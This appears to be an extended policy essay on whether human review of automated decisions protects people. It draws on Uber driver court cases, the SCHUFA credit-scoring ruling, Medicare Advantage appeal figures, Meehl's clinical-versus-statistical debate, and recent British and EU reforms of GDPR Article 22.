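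Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. Three of the messages gave no details of the alleged fraud. Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious behavior, and that two employees from a specialist team then investigated and had to agree before a driver lost an account. According to the law firm De Clercq, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention in 2021.

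The Amsterdam Court of Appeal was more demanding in April 2023. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by another law firm, BDK Advokati, Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced three of the four decisions, and the court saw no evidence that it had contacted those drivers or let them give their side. The court held that those three decisions were solely automated. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who had advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before the deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible.

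*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) observes that an outsider can almost never prove that a human really made a decision. The court addressed this problem by expecting Uber to explain what its employees had contributed and by treating contact with the driver as evidence of human involvement. Looking for contact is sensible because it leaves a record and gives the reviewer a chance to learn something the software did not have. However, a company could still pass the test with a five-minute interview that has no effect on the decision.

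The three drivers also won the right to know the factors behind the decisions and their relative weights. Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold everything, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on this case and two related ones. But that October the District Court found that Uber had not complied in two drivers' cases and owed them €584,000 in penalties, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, an account by ADCU, the union that backed them.

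The Court of Appeal limited this right to people subject to solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not solely automated. In the fourth driver's case, the interview that counted as human involvement also weakened the driver's claim to information. A platform that lets people contest a decision with a person may therefore owe them less of the information they need to contest it.

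In the Luxembourg case, the human and the algorithm were in different companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to meet their payments, and lenders use the scores. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts that a consumer who was refused credit because of a score asked SCHUFA to explain the scoring and erase the data. SCHUFA replied that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decision.

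In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract, the National Law Review explains. The court noted that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore still covers the score when a bank employee nominally approves each refusal. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes that a company could comply with the AI Act's rules on human oversight and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

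The ruling is based on how closely outcomes follow the score, which is easier to establish than what an employee was thinking. But close agreement doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because if a machine is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 95% of the time. To tell her apart from someone who accepts every result, a court would need to know what happened in the other 5% of cases.

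These rulings answer much of Green's point about the law's wording, at least in the EU. The UK now permits most solely automated decisions by default, although *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people may contest them. The rulings do less to address his worry that remedies can be slow and onerous in practice, even for people who seek them. The Amsterdam drivers initially lost despite having a union's support. In another case, a French human rights group complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, and the Dutch data protection authority fined the company nearly €825 million in August 2026. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found no human intervention in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent ones for low ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations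 and plans to appeal, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026).

### What appeals reveal about 1,000 denials

The Medicare Advantage figures give some idea of how many people use a right to review, and so of how much Green's objection about the burden on them matters. Insurers in the program often require prior authorization, which means they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the data do not separate machine decisions from human ones,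 so they are not evidence of how often algorithms go wrong.

Out of 1,000 denials, then, about 115 lead to an appeal. Insurers overturn 93 of these and uphold 22. Nobody challenges the other 885.

The 80.7% rate doesn't mean that about 807 of the 1,000 denials were wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. A doctor is more likely to appeal when she has strong evidence, and she may let a denial stand if she had doubts about the request herself. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean that the insurer misjudged the information it had, because, as KFF notes, the original request may have lacked the necessary documents. In that case the denial was correct given what was in the file, even though it was wrong for the patient, much like the decision about the man with the insurance payout.

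For simplicity, count every overturned denial as wrong and every upheld one as right. The number of wrong denials could then be anywhere from 93, if all 885 unchallenged denials were correct, to 978, if none were. The share of wrong denials that the appeals process corrects depends almost entirely on this unknown:

| Assumed share of the 885 unchallenged denials that were wrong | Wrong denials that nobody challenged | All wrong denials | Share corrected on appeal |
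|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44 | 137 | 68% |
| 20% | 177 | 270 | 34% |
| 50% | 443 | 536 | 17% |
| 80.7% | 714 | 807 | 12% |

If more than about 10.5% of the unchallenged denials are wrong, appeals correct fewer than half of the errors.

There is some reason to think the true share is not tiny. Between 2019 and 2024, the proportion of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, while insurers kept overturning more than eight in ten of the appealed denials. If the people with the best cases had appealed first, the success rate should have dropped as others joined them. It stayed high, which suggests that people who had not been appealing also had good cases, although the mix of denials may have changed too. For admissions to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, the inspector general found that patients or their doctors appealed 18% of denials and insurers overturned 95% of those.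 HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* concludes that insurers had initially refused some patients necessary care, and raises concerns about the denials that nobody appealed.

But success rates on appeal vary too much to generalize from one group to another. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reported from a companion study that in 2024 insurers overturned only 36% of denials on appeal for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, people appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals. The 2025 figures don't resolve this variation, because insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received.

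An insurer could estimate what share of its unchallenged denials were wrong by reopening a random sample of them. A sample of 400 would give a margin of error of about five percentage points. The reviewers would have to ask patients and doctors for whatever the file lacked, or they would miss the errors that are only found on appeal.

The appeal figures have at least brought insurers more scrutiny, which counts against the critics' claim that review reduces it. The inspector general used them to recommend that Medicare's administrators address problems in the initial decisions on nursing care. But organizations also cite their appeals processes in their own defense. When the Dutch authority fined Uber, the company replied that its drivers could dispute suspensions.

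### Whether review on request is enough

Review on request can be enough on its own if waiting does little harm and most people with a good case ask for one. A refused phone contract may meet both conditions, since the customer knows about the refusal and can probably manage for a week while someone looks at it again.

Being able to contest a decision with someone is not enough when the decision immediately cuts off a person's income or medical care. A driver who gets his account back has still lost weeks of fares, and a patient may have gone without rehabilitation when she needed it most. Benefits claimants also often have nobody to appeal for them, as doctors can for patients. In Michigan, the right to appeal did not protect thousands of unemployed people whom a state computer system falsely accused of fraud.

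For decisions like these, the argument from contestation supports a hearing before the decision takes effect, but gives much less support to having an official only look over the output beforehand. She would have the same data the machine used, and the man with the insurance payout would lose his benefit anyway. The agency should tell him what it proposes to do and why, and let him answer someone with the power to stop it. The fourth Uber driver got something close to this, though without the full explanation.

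Such hearings would cost less than reviewing every case, because only people who face an adverse decision need one. Medicare Advantage insurers approved more than 90% of requests in full, but the rest would still lead to 4.1 million hearings a year if everyone affected wanted one. An agency that suspects ongoing fraud may also have to act first and hold the hearing within days afterward.

Organizations can take on some of the burden of contesting decisions for individuals. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for group rights to contest AI systems, and the Uber litigation suggests why they might help. A union can pay once for lawyers and experts that no single driver could afford, which addresses the fixed cost that worried Citron.

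People who never open the letter are harder to protect. Those who would not appeal after losing a benefit may not respond to a warning beforehand either. An official could telephone them and would reach some. For the rest, she has only the file, so her review will help them only if she can spot the machine's mistakes on her own.

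## Models meet cases they were not built for

The simplest argument for discretion is that a reviewer who predicts worse than a machine on average can still correct it when she knows something relevant that its designers left out. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example in 1954. A formula based on a man's habits predicts that he will go to the cinema on Friday night, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, so she predicts that he will stay at home. She is right to ignore the formula, even if it has beaten her at every earlier prediction. An official who has only a file can also correct a model if the file contains a caseworker's notes that the model does not use.

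In 1957 Meehl wrote that clinicians should overrule a formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom". He had reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and in nearly all of them the formulas did at least as well. He kept the exception narrow because a broken leg is unusually good evidence. Anyone can check that the leg is broken, the injury keeps almost everybody at home whatever else is true of them, and the prediction needs no doubtful theory. A psychologist's feeling that a patient is different rarely has these advantages.

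Some arithmetic supports him. In the earlier example, the machine gets 100 of its 1,000 decisions wrong. Suppose a reviewer thinks a certain sign marks people as unusual, and it is present in 40% of the wrong decisions and 20% of the right ones. The sign is real evidence, since it is twice as common among the errors. But if she overrides the machine whenever she sees it, she corrects 40 errors and creates 180. At this error rate, a sign must be more than nine times as common among wrong decisions as among right ones before overriding on it reduces the number of errors. Most hunches probably fail that test, though a broken leg easily passes it.

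Some of Meehl's opponents thought formulas should not be used to judge individuals at all. Gordon Allport, another American psychologist, imagined a delinquent from a broken home in a population where 80% of such delinquents reoffend. He called it a "fatal non-sequitur" to conclude that this delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. Like Susienka's claim about probability, this goes too far, because an official who knows nothing else about the delinquent has no better figure to use. The observer in the cinema example overrides the formula because she knows a further fact about the man, not because he is unique.

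### Individual justice

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) discusses a more careful form of Allport's concern, the ideal of individual justice. It holds that people deserve to be assessed on their own qualities and circumstances, not on generalizations about groups they happen to belong to. Binns traces the idea to Aristotle, who thought that general statements about human behavior cannot always be right. German lawyers call this ideal *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case.

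However detailed a model is, it scores people by generalizing from others like them. Suppose a lender's model uses income, debts and home address. Everyone with the same three values gets the same score. Adding age and occupation makes each group smaller, but people who match on all five still get the same score, based on how often similar borrowers repaid in the past. Binns points out that this is true even of models that computer scientists call individually fair, which generalize about smaller groups by giving similar results to people who are similar in ways relevant to the task.

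Binns thinks a human reviewer might do better by considering information about the person that the algorithm does not, and by reasoning about mitigating circumstances in ways that the algorithm could not. He says only that a reviewer "may be able to" serve individual justice, and that such attention is occasionally needed. Geddes (2022) goes further in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, arguing that predictive algorithms draw their authority from facts about populations, and that judges' growing use of them is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualized justice.

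Strict individual justice is too much to expect of anyone, because an official would have to disregard whatever she had learned from similar past cases. Human judges have to generalize too, as Huq noted about bail. Still, a judge can consider a defendant's new job when the model has no input for it, and decide how much it matters in his situation. A defense of human review needs only this ability. But the difference between reviewer and model then depends partly on how much information each has, so a model with richer data would reduce it.

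### Rules fixed before the case arrives

Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, focus more on when the thinking happens. They start from Michael Lipsky, who used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for police officers, judges, teachers and others who apply policy to the people in front of them. These officials also make policy in practice. For example, traffic officers who ignore drivers slightly over the speed limit in effect raise it. A street-level algorithm likewise makes decisions directly about people and fills gaps in the written policy.

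An official who meets an unfamiliar case can revise her understanding of the rule before she decides. An algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, sometimes with high confidence, and its developers can correct it only afterwards, if anyone notices the mistake. Alkhatib and Bernstein illustrate this with Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008 that the company had acted against photos of them breastfeeding, it allowed such photos. Its moderators then had to decide whether the exemption covered a photo in which the baby was not feeding, or one with an older child, an adult or an animal at the breast. They debated what each answer would imply before they drew the line. Facebook's later nudity-detection software removed several of these kinds of photo without any such debate, because of the data it had learned from.

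A reviewer can prevent this kind of error only if she sees the case before the decision takes effect and has the authority to reinterpret the rule. Checking that the software applied the rule correctly would not help the mothers, because the rule itself was unclear about their photos. Most review mandates do not give reviewers that authority. Alkhatib and Bernstein also want remedies after the decision, such as letting people compare their case with earlier ones the algorithm handled and argue that theirs is different.

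Officials and algorithms differed more in 2019 than they do now, because a language model can read a policy, consider an unfamiliar photo and weigh reasons before it answers. The argument still applies to many of the tools that courts and agencies use, since a fixed risk score such as COMPAS can do none of this. When a policy doesn't cover a case, even a model that reasons well is choosing what the policy should be, and Facebook may reasonably want its own staff to make that choice.

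### A right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, turn the concern about unusual cases into a legal claim. They argue that a decision-maker must not presume that a data-driven rule suits a particular person, even if the rule is very accurate on average. She may use it to harm him only after taking care to rule out that he is an exception. The care must be in proportion to the possible harm, so a cursory look is enough when little is at stake.

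Defenders of individual review take their main precedent from American sentencing law. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime before imposing one. In 2012 it applied similar reasoning to juveniles facing life without parole.

The right requires a decision-maker to weigh the possible harm against how much the rule takes into account about the person and how uncertain its prediction remains. More information reduces some uncertainty but not all. Cen and Raghavan imagine someone deciding whether to confine a newborn for life because a model predicts that the child will commit murder. Even if the model used every fact available at birth, confining the child would be outrageous, because so much that affects the child's conduct has yet to happen.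 Extra detail can even make a prediction less reliable. If a medical model compares a patient with similar past patients, adding her weight at every age leaves fewer people to compare her with.

A decision can violate this right even if it is correct. A judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would sometimes reach the right result, but nobody should accept the method. A careful decision can also respect the right and turn out to be mistaken. This helps people who cannot prove an error. A man refused bail can never show that he would have returned to court, but he can argue that the judge had too little reason to be confident that he wouldn't. The reviewer then asks whether the prediction is certain enough to justify this harm to this person, and does not have to prove it false.

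That makes overriding easier to justify than it was on Meehl's terms. Suppose 10% of a model's refusals are wrong, and wrongly refusing someone is four times as bad as wrongly approving someone. A reviewer should then overturn a refusal if she thinks the chance that it is wrong is more than one in five. To justify overturning it, a sign that the person is an exception must be more than 2.25 times as common among wrong refusals as among right ones, instead of the nine times required if both errors were equally bad. But an agency that weighs the harms this way should also make its model approve more borderline applicants, which it can do without a reviewer.

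Cen and Raghavan apply their right to machines as well as to the people who use them, so it is not quite a right to human review. A model could partly satisfy it by refusing nobody when its uncertainty is high. They still see an advantage in human judgement, because a judge can consider a new fact, such as a defendant's volunteer work, while most of the models they discuss accept only a fixed set of inputs. The right supports human review most clearly when those inputs leave out something important about the person.

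### Missing facts, missing values and new circumstances

A model can leave something out in several ways, and a reviewer needs different things to put each of them right.

The simplest omission is a fact missing from the data. Cen and Raghavan describe a computer science department that chooses graduate students only by their undergraduate subject and grades. It may reject good applicants who studied something else but have since gained relevant work experience, because it cannot distinguish them from applicants without that experience. The broken leg and the source of the insurance payout that led to a man losing his benefits are also omissions of this kind. A reviewer can correct the decision only if she learns the missing fact from an application letter, a conversation or her own inquiries.

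A model can also be given all the relevant facts and still leave out a value. Developers train a model to predict a target outcome, which may cover only part of the decision's purpose. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi imagine a law school whose algorithm looks for applicants who will pass the bar exam and get a lucrative job. The algorithm might rank a future public-interest lawyer low because it accurately predicts that she will earn little. More facts about her would not correct the ranking. Someone has to decide that the school also exists to train people like her, and how much that should count.

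Finally, new circumstances can arise after developers train a model. Alkhatib and Bernstein give the example of a new slur. A moderation algorithm that has never seen the word is likely to misjudge posts that contain it, and to do so confidently. A moderator who has heard people use the word can recognize an insult at once. She needs knowledge from outside the case, which may be missing from the file as well as from the model.

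These differences affect how much an individual reviewer can achieve. A missing value distorts the law school's judgement of every applicant, so the future public-interest lawyer is hardly an exception. If a sympathetic admissions officer overrides the algorithm for her, similar applicants will still depend on who reads their applications. The school would do better to change the target or stop using the algorithm. A new slur may appear first in a single post and then in thousands a week later. The first moderator to notice it does the most good by telling the people who maintain the system. The case for a reviewer is strongest with the broken leg, because it affects only one man.

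### What discretion costs

An official with the discretion to help the man with the broken leg can also favor people she likes. Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge that judges might dismiss cases involving white people more often than those involving people of color. Well-meaning officials can create unfair patterns too. If an instructor waives a course requirement for every student who asks, and women ask less often than men, more men will get in without it. Lipsky thought street-level officials could not escape this conflict. As Green explains, they have to follow rules to treat everyone equally and also respond to each person's circumstances, and there is no objective way to balance the two.

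Solove and Matsumi reply that inconsistency has some advantages. A biased algorithm applies its bias to everyone it assesses, while human officials' biases vary and each official affects fewer cases. Cen and Raghavan make a similar point about hiring. If many employers use the same algorithm and it underrates an applicant, they may all reject her, whereas human recruiters make different mistakes, so one might hire her. This argument is good where people can try again elsewhere, but it does little for a defendant, who gets only one judge. It supports variety among decision-makers, which employers could also get by using different algorithms.

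People also see too many broken legs. Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded in 1989 that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find more exceptions than there are. Every case has some unusual detail, so a reviewer looking for a reason to depart from the machine will usually find one. She may never learn that she was wrong, particularly if she refuses someone who then has no chance to prove it. Evidence is needed to tell whether officials' overrides improve decisions in practice, but the arithmetic gives no reason to expect improvement from discretion alone.

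An agency could apply Meehl's test by requiring a reviewer who overrides the model to name a fact that the model lacks and a colleague could check, and to explain why it changes the result. This would exclude many hunches, but also some of what Binns and Solove and Matsumi want from a human. The test works much better when a model lacks relevant facts than when it leaves out relevant values. For example, an official who thinks that a young mother deserves another chance may be weighing the same facts as the model but taking a different view of what matters.

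Solove and Matsumi, like Crootof and colleagues, doubt that human and machine judgement combine easily. They argue that an algorithm draws attention to whatever it can measure, and so changes the decision it is supposed to inform. Once a judge has a risk score, the argument in court may shift from how much the risk of reoffending should affect a sentence to whether the score is accurate. The judge will probably have to justify herself at length if she departs from the score for reasons that are hard to quantify, but not if she follows it.

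This is a serious difficulty for anyone who expects a reviewer to add the values that a model lacks, since the model may draw her attention away from them. It is less of a problem when the model lacks facts, because an observer who knows about the broken leg will not forget it when a formula predicts a trip to the cinema. Solove and Matsumi think institutions have adopted algorithms too eagerly, and that some decisions about people's lives call for flexible human judgement more than for uniformity, so they are not arguing for decisions without people.

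### Repairing the model instead

Green's advice to improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides applies to all three kinds of omission. On this view, a reviewer who keeps finding the same omission is compensating for a fault the agency should have fixed.

He is right about recurring omissions. The graduate department can ask about work experience and add it to its model, and the law school can reconsider what it wants to predict. If they rely on reviewers instead, applicants will get different results for no good reason, and the model will look better than it is.

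Defenders reply that nobody can list a model's exceptions in advance. Cen and Raghavan point out that if a decision-maker could identify the exceptions beforehand, she would correct the rule for them. The exceptions that remain are those nobody has found. Repairs can also create new exceptions, because adding data or adjusting a model's objective may change the results for people whom the original problem didn't affect. Abandoning the model doesn't remove exceptions either, because a written rule also has them, and an official who decides without a model or a rule exercises the same discretion a reviewer would.

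Green could answer that a model need not list its exceptions if it can flag unfamiliar cases for a person to review. Developers can measure how far a case lies from the model's training data, which may catch some strange inputs but will not reveal a fact missing from the data. The man with the broken leg looks ordinary to the formula because his recorded age, habits and past visits to the cinema are the same as the day before.

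So the reply shows that some exceptions will remain however much a model is improved, but not that a reviewer will find them. She has an advantage over the model's designers because she sees the case when it happens and may learn more about it than the model's inputs contain, as screeners on Allegheny County's child protection hotline do when they listen to a caller. An official who sees only those inputs, and has two minutes for each case, will know no more about the broken leg than the formula's designers did.

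## Dropping the requirement may simply remove the human

Most critics of review mandates want something stronger in their place. Green would make agencies show publicly that an algorithm works before they use it, and Huq would give people a right to a well-calibrated machine that they could enforce in court. Defenders of individual review can agree that either would protect people better than a hurried caseworker does. They can still oppose dropping the mandate, because a legislature that repeals it may never pass a replacement, leaving people without either protection.

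Suppose the stronger rule would give people 100 units of protection, the present mandate gives them 25, and having neither gives them none. If the legislature repeals the mandate and then has a 20% chance of passing the stronger rule, repeal is worth 20 units on average, so keeping the mandate is better. At 30%, repeal is better. The break-even chance is 25%, and it falls as the mandate protects people less. A mandate that protects nobody is not worth keeping, however unlikely the stronger rule is, and if it does harm by making bad systems look safe, the legislature should repeal it even if nothing replaces it. The political argument for human review therefore works only if reviewers do at least some good.

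Green does not want governments simply to remove human oversight, so this argument is not an objection to him. It is aimed at politicians who might accept his complaint about reviewers and ignore the rest. Two attempts to loosen Article 22 of the GDPR, one in Britain and one in the EU, give some idea of how likely that is.

### Britain's attempt at repeal

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but its government soon looked for ways to lighten it. Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked the Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform, led by the former Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith, for ideas, and in June 2021 it recommended removing Article 22. According to Computer Weekly's *UK taskforce calls for cutting GDPR protections*, the taskforce called the article "burdensome, costly and impractical" for organizations that wanted to automate routine work, because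 they had to run a separate manual process for anyone who opted out. It also complained that the law often ruled out automated systems that performed better than people.

The taskforce wrote that if removing the whole article seemed too radical, the government should at least permit automated decisions and remove human review of them. According to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary, *Government Taskforce Recommends UK GDPR Reform*, this fallback would also have let organizations give only basic explanations of their systems. An applicant refused a loan would have lost human review of the decision and much of the information needed to challenge it.

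The taskforce proposed replacing the requirement with a "legitimate or public interest test" for automated profiling, and wanted the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, to issue guidance on applying it. The test contained very little when the government consulted the public later that year. According to *Removing the right to human review*, a response from the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, the government asked whether the law should permit solely automated decisions that had a lawful ground under Article 6 of the UK GDPR and complied with the rest of data protection law. Every use of personal data already has to meet these conditions, so the government was offering to replace Article 22 with rules that were already in force, which is what defenders of review fear.

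Open Rights Group replied that repeal would shift a burden from organizations to individuals, who would have to monitor decisions themselves. Gemma Galdon Clavell, director of the algorithmic auditing consultancy Eticas, told Computer Weekly that the human in the loop also represents the body that has to take responsibility for a decision. She complained that the taskforce explained thoroughly why Article 22 should go but hardly mentioned how to protect the purpose of human oversight. Her view is interesting because she sells audits, which are among the things critics would like to replace the reviewer with. She had seen human intervention reintroduce bias, but she blamed bad practice and still thought removing the article was wrong.

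The Information Commissioner also objected, and in 2022 the government gave up the idea of removing Article 22. The Law Gazette reported that the government admitted the vast majority of respondents opposed the removal and considered human review of important decisions a key safeguard.

People who answer consultations are not a random sample of the public, and the government had another reason to hesitate over repealing Article 22. The day after the taskforce reported, EU member states voted to let personal data flow freely to Britain on condition that British law kept protecting it well, and repeal might have put that at risk. Still, human review seems to have a political advantage over the alternatives. People who have never read a data protection law know what it means to ask for a human, and some will object when a government proposes to take that away. They seem less likely to defend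 a technical safeguard such as a calibration standard.

### What the 2025 Act keeps and loses

The government had dropped its plan to repeal Article 22 but still intended to reform it. Three years later, under a different governing party, Parliament passed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026.

The old article let an organization leave a significant decision entirely to a machine only if the decision was necessary for a contract, the law authorized it, or the person had explicitly consented. The new articles drop these conditions for most decisions. An organization may now automate them if it provides four safeguards:

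- It tells people about the decision.
- It lets them make representations.
- It lets them obtain human intervention.
- It lets them contest the decision.

A stricter rule still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as medical records. Fully automating them requires either explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and in the second case the decision must also be necessary for a contract or have a basis in law. An organization also may not fully automate a significant decision if it relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a legal ground for using personal data that the same Act created. Under these articles alone, an agency could fully automate a decision about housing benefit based on income and rent, but would find it harder to automate one about disability benefit based on a diagnosis.

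People therefore keep a right to a human, but they have to ask for one after the decision, where the law used to require an official to make it. If people in Britain challenged automated refusals as often as Medicare Advantage patients appeal denials, a person would look at about 115 of every 1,000 refusals. The comparison is rough, since British claimants seldom have a doctor to appeal for them, and organizations could already automate many decisions under the old exceptions.

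The Act also gives defenders of review some things they wanted. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, which puts into statute a test that used to rest on regulators' guidance. The duty to tell people about automated decisions helps them contest those decisions. A company that may automate openly also has less reason to employ a powerless clerk like the one at the motor vehicle office.

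How well the new test works will depend partly on ministers, who can make regulations under Article 22D on what counts as meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to rule out a two-second glance at a screen or to declare it sufficient. They can also add to the four safeguards, but not amend them, and both Houses of Parliament must approve any regulations. None of the four requires an organization to show that its system is accurate. The power to add more looks wide enough to cover such a duty, so critics could get part of the replacement they want without another Act.

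Parliament set different standards for the police and the intelligence services. Law enforcement bodies may withhold the four safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, whether or not anyone asks. This is sensible because a suspect who does not know about a decision cannot request a review of it. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision therefore falls outside that definition if an officer could have intervened but never looked at the case, which makes the rule very open to rubber-stamping.

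### Automation under another name

In March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on the new articles, including its test of meaningful involvement, and asked for comments. It also published a draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), which it promised to revise when it issued the final guidance. The assessment contains some of the few available figures on how British organizations check their systems.

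In 2024, only 1% of businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported using automated decision-making. The ICO thinks these figures are low partly because many organizations describe their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". It infers that many of these systems retain some human involvement. It may be right, but organizations choose these labels themselves, and the figures would be just as low if their reviewers approved everything. In financial firms, 55% of AI applications involved automated decision-making in 2024, but only 2% were fully autonomous. For applications that automate decisions without being fully autonomous, the legal position depends on what the people involved actually do.

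Under the old law, a firm could use a token reviewer to avoid a near-ban, and it can now use one to avoid the four safeguards. If a lender calls its model "decision support" and nobody challenges that label, an applicant it refuses has no right under the new articles to be told about the model, respond to it or contest the result. The safeguards are easier to comply with than a ban, so firms have less reason than before to keep a token reviewer, but they still have some.

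The ICO also cites a government survey of organizations that use AI, in which 84% said they checked the outputs, 67% said they checked them significantly, and 2% reported no oversight. The survey gives defenders only limited evidence that human review is already normal, because it covered AI in general, including uses that make no decisions about people, and the organizations were describing their own behavior. They also reported effort rather than results, so an employee who reads every output carefully and agrees with all of them has checked significantly, even though she has caught no errors.

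In another survey that the ICO quotes, 91% of British adults had concerns about computers making important decisions about them without human input. These concerns help explain why repeal was unpopular, and they also give firms a commercial reason to say that a person is involved.

### The European proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The EU's Article 22 has the same three exceptions as the old British one. The package would reword it to say that organizations may make solely automated decisions, but only in those three situations. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions.

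That change alone does not alter which cases the law covers, because a law that forbids something except in three situations has the same scope as one that allows it only in those three. The new wording might still influence judges, who tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly.

EDRi's other objection is more serious, because the Commission also wanted to widen the exception that lets a company automate a decision necessary for a contract. On a strict reading, a lender whose staff could assess loan applications cannot use this exception, because it does not need to automate them. The Commission's text would have let the lender use it even if its staff could make the same decisions. Since people can make almost any decision about a contract given enough time, this change would have removed most of the condition's effect.

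The proposal then went to the European Parliament and to the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate. The Council's first compromise text, in February 2026, dropped the change to Article 22, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this. The Presidency, the government that chairs the Council's talks, said in an April note that it had reinstated a milder version of the amendment (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). People would keep their right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and the three exceptions would not change. The looser idea of necessity moved to recital 38, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles.

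In a draft negotiating position from June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the recital explains that a company may leave a decision to a machine even if a human could also make it. Recitals do not bind anyone by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles, so a lender might gain nearly as much from this version as from the Commission's.

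If a machine refused an applicant a loan under the June draft, she could still give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. For contracts, the draft would therefore move human involvement from before the decision to after it, as the British Act does. This would affect borrowers and Uber drivers more than benefit claimants, because a welfare agency would normally still need a law authorizing the automation.

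*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that ambassadors failed to agree on the package on 7 October 2026 and settled the Council's position two weeks later. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The German objections that Rudl (2026) describes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* were about cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. White's report for privacy professionals, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, covers cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data but does not mention Article 22. Few people outside the negotiations are likely to have noticed what happened to that article.

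Negotiations on a final text can start only after Parliament adopts its position, which is due in February 2027. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported in June that a joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft. Parliament may therefore resist the looser test.

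### Cost, and one sentence about bad outputs

The public case for loosening Article 22 was mostly about money. In its June draft, the Council justifies the whole package by the need to stimulate innovation and cut compliance costs, especially for businesses. It justifies the change to Article 22 by legal certainty, and it doesn't cite reviewers' failure to correct machines as a reason for either. If the false-assurance critique had persuaded politicians to make the change, defenders could fairly accuse the critics of helping to remove the human.

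The British taskforce also argued mainly from cost, but it came close to the critique once. It pointed out that Article 22 does not apply where people meaningfully review an algorithm's output, and that in many such cases the output "may well be wrong, not explainable or biased". Green would agree, but he concludes that agencies should have to prove that their systems work, whereas the taskforce concluded that the law should stop requiring a reviewer. The observation supports either conclusion, depending on what one thinks people should get instead of human review.

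So something like the critique appeared in one case for repeal, and that repeal failed. It is also unclear whether businesses were demanding it. Tech Monitor quoted one commentator, Ross, as saying that the industry had not been calling for the change. The ICO cites a survey in which 34% of larger British firms named regulatory compliance as a top barrier to adopting AI, but it treats this as a sign that firms need clearer rules, which guidance could provide without removing anyone's rights.

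Critics therefore have little reason to keep quiet for fear that governments will use their arguments, since governments that wanted savings found their own. But the wish to save money makes it more plausible that, as defenders predict, dropping the requirement may simply remove the human. A legislature that dropped human review because it gave false assurance would presumably want to replace it with something better, while one that dropped it to save money would have no such reason, because independent testing costs money too.

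### Whether a hollow mandate blocks reform

Critics can reply that keeping an ineffective mandate also has a political drawback. Agencies already answer criticism of their algorithms by pointing to the people who use them. Legislators can likewise point to the mandate and tell voters that they have dealt with the problem.

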